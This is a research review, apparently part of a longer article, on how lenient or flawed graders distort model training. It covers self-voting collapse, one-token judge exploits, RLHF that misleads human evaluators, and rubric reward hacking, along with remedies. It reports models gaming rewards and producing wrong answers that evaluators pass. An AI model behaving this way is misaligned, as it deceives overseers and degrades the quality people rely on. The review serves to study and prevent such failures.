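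The feedback made it easier to turn a vague complaint into a specific one, because the reviewer no longer had to find the weak sentence or the relevant passage. But the trial measured how well the reviews were written rather than how accurate their verdicts were. A more specific review can still overrate a paper, and longer discussions don't show that the changed scores were better. Planting errors in some papers would have tested more directly whether feedback helps reviewers find faults.

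Reviewers who see a model's full review before forming their own opinion may adopt its leniency along with its useful points. Fichtl and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers judge the paper first and then use the model to look for anything they missed. In 2026, NeurIPS is testing assistance by randomly assigning volunteer reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a model, or with structured help. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. This design should make it easier to separate a model's effect on review quality from the choices of the people who use one.

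## Training a model on the verdicts of a lenient grader

Training a language model on a grader's verdicts changes what the model writes next, whereas a conference reviewer who overrates a bad paper doesn't change the paper. If the grader wrongly passes one kind of bad answer, training makes that kind more common, so the grader's false-pass rate rises even though the grader hasn't changed.

### How a verdict changes the model

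Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If 4 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.25. The program adjusts the model to make answers like the passing ones more likely and answers like the failing ones less likely, then repeats with new questions. If all 16 answers pass, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

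The grader can be a program that checks the final answer against a key, a language-model judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human ratings. In each case, training reinforces the answers that the grader rates highly, whether or not they are good. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

### A pass rate that rises while accuracy falls

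Suppose half of a model's answers are good, 10% are bad but persuasive, and 40% are obviously bad. The grader passes 80% of the good answers, 90% of the persuasive bad ones and 15% of the obviously bad ones, which makes 30% of bad answers overall. Suppose also that each round of training changes the share of each kind in proportion to how often it passes:

new share = old share × pass rate for that kind ÷ overall pass rate

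After one round, persuasive bad answers make up 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.55, or 16%. The table continues the calculation, which uses invented numbers and a simpler rule than real training does.

| Rounds of training | Good answers | Persuasive bad answers | Obviously bad answers | Measured pass rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 81% | 83% |
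| 10 | 61% | 39% | 0% | 84% | 90% |
| 20 | 32% | 68% | 0% | 87% | 90% |
| 30 | 13% | 87% | 0% | 89% | 90% |

Accuracy improves at first because the grader is good at removing obviously bad answers. Once those are gone, accuracy falls because the grader passes persuasive bad answers slightly more often than good ones. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see improvement throughout. Correcting the pass rate with error rates measured before training, as in the section on language-model judges, would overstate accuracy even more. After 20 rounds, the corrected estimate is (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.5, or 114%, when the true accuracy is 32%.

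If the grader had passed 95% of good answers, good answers would eventually have replaced the persuasive bad ones. But on a hard question a model may almost never produce a good answer, so the persuasive bad ones get nearly all the reward.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that add up

A grader can make many mistakes and still teach. How much it teaches depends partly on the gap between its pass rates for good and bad answers, the same gap that limits the correction of a judge's pass rate:

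J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, explains that the learning signal shrinks by this factor if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors only slow learning when J is above zero, because wrong answers still die out, but wrong answers take over when J is below zero.

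In the example above, J starts at 0.5, but the model still eventually gets worse. One number can't describe the grader's errors there because they depend on the kind of bad answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction by writing a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, with reward hacking as growth in the bias. Leniency does harm only when it varies between answers, because subtracting the group's average removes any leniency that applies equally to all of them.

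Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They took one set of answers from a small model, calculated the direction in which different rewards would push the model, and compared each direction with the one that correct verdicts would give. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite.

When they reversed 20% of the verdicts at random, agreement was 1.01, which is within the margin of error of 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule, failing the longest correct answers and passing the shortest wrong ones, agreement fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed by this rule, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

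Because each update adds up verdicts on many questions, random errors in the verdicts mostly cancel, while errors that follow a shared rule accumulate. A question's own verdicts account for less than 1% of the change an update makes to the model's answer to that question.

Real lenient graders can fall on the harmless side of this line. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which models were trained to write programs and rewarded for passing test suites that let some faulty programs through. The average share of false passes stayed flat or fell during training. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on a predictable group of tasks, which the average did not show.

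### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some developers replace the answer key with the model's own most common answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every answer that matched it. This grading method works as long as the most common answer is usually right.

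The early results were surprisingly good. On two of three sets of training problems, the model at its peak did about as well as one trained with the true answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, it reached 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true answers. In all three cases, its accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at roughly double its level before training.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Its 32 attempts at each problem now agreed perfectly but contained no information about the right answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder case in which a model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer.

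The collapse is expected in theory, because the reward never favoured truth over agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this kind of training drives the model towards always giving the answer it already gives most often, even if that answer is wrong.

The proof makes it harder to understand why the method ever helps, since the vote only picks out what the model already tends to say. Wilson and colleagues argue that it helps because, when the vote is right on most problems, what the model learns from them carries over to the rest. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own votes for 20 steps and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. Afterwards it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

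Even in this favourable case, training on true answers improved the model more. Across 500 test problems, it raised the accuracy of a single answer by 26 percentage points, compared with 24 for training on votes. The gap was larger for the most common of 64 answers, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers but only to 77.2% with votes. Training on votes mainly made the model more consistent at giving answers it could already find.

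These runs were short, and Wilson and colleagues warn that Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a mathematics-specialised Qwen model stayed stable under long training on its own votes, and only on mathematics. The other models eventually failed. Self-agreement therefore seems useful for a limited time in a subject the model already knows well, but we would not rely on it elsewhere.

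### Passing responses with nothing in them

A language-model judge may not use an answer key properly, so providing one may not prevent this kind of collapse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response against a reference answer. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They became generic phrases that contained no solution, and the judge kept passing them.

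Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges the reference answers to five sets of questions, along with ten contentless responses, so every pass was a false pass. The table shows results on one set, which covers many subjects.

| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Rate for the worst of the ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
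| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The strongest judges of the time almost never made the mistake on these questions, so language-model judges can avoid it. But even a rare false pass can matter in training, because a model that writes thousands of answers may find the one kind that the judge wrongly passes, and training then makes that kind common.

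Saving effort doesn't explain these passes well, because failing an empty response takes hardly any work. Lack of skill doesn't either, because larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. Removing the question from the prompt helped substantially, but asking the judge to reason step by step or taking a vote of several verdicts did not reliably help. We guess that a judge that sees the question may work out the answer itself and then credit the response with it.

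Retraining the judge worked best. The researchers started with 160,000 graded examples and added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, all marked as fails. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge passed almost none of the contentless responses on any of the five sets, even though those responses were not in its training data. It also remained accurate on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 against human verdicts, so it had not simply become stricter overall. The repair covers one known weakness, and the experiment doesn't show what other weaknesses a model would find if developers trained it against the new judge for long enough.

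### People who approved more wrong answers

Human graders may face the same problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained on imitations of human approval. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to test it.

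The training reward for the stories came from one of two reward models, one imitating people's judgements of such arguments and the other the preferences of chatbot users. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people rely on simple tests.

| Task and reward | False-pass rate before training | False-pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
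| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's work after training, but hardly any more of it was correct. Training had made the faults harder to find, because the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds compared with 540).

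There is now serious doubt about how far this applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The model in training was given only the opening, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could favour arguments only for sounding correct.

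When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story and used a newer model that could read it, training on chatbot preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose instructions had also been cut short in about a third of cases.

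According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the evaluators' information, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. Some grading does work that way, but the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing text. We think the study shows that people pass more wrong answers from a model trained only to sound right, but it does not establish that ordinary training on human approval produces such a model.

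Other evidence suggests the risk is real. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also increased. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that commercial systems trained on users' reactions have learned to mislead people.

### Rubrics for questions without an answer key

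Developers increasingly train models on open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, by having a language-model judge check each answer against a list of criteria for that question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three much more capable models regraded the answers during training, but their grades did not affect the reward.

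Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the model's apparent gains late in training were not real by the panel's standard. Part of the rise might have occurred even if the model had not learned to exploit the judge, because once a model has satisfied the easy criteria, more of its new credits will be for borderline cases. But the judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model also lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450. With the stronger judge, the model kept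 improving until the end of training.

The judges gave undeserved credit in three familiar ways. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed a claim that the answer had not made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. These mistakes were about equally common, and their proportions barely changed during training or differed between the two judges. The weak judge made about seven times as many of them as the other.

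A stricter judge could not correct a poor rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the same answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing everything that could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

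The panel is also made up of language models, so it may share some of the judges' faults, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. Still, these results fit Wilson and colleagues' account. A habit of crediting partial answers applies to every question, so its errors add up instead of cancelling.

### Checking a grader against the model it trains

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and checked the model's answers to them against the true ones during training. Accuracy on this sample peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so a developer could have kept the model from that step. The check has to use the model's current answers, because a false-pass rate measured before training may not apply to the answers the model gives later.

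When true answers aren't available, developers can have a stronger judge regrade samples, as Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) both do. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the same model would be to write them without it. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own reward did not indicate that peak.

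Stopping early saves the best version of the model but prevents further learning. To train for longer, Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. The model could then no longer raise its reward by changing what counted as correct, and training stayed stable with similar accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' setting, however, fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave much less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems, where votes are more often right. The model kept improving through three passes and roughly matched a model trained on the whole set with true answers.

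*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find loopholes in rubrics before training by simulating how a model might exploit each rubric, then repairing it. *Rubric Dropout* varies the reward during training so that a fixed template no longer earns full credit. Both make exploitation harder, but a developer would still need an independent check to know whether the model had found another way to pass.
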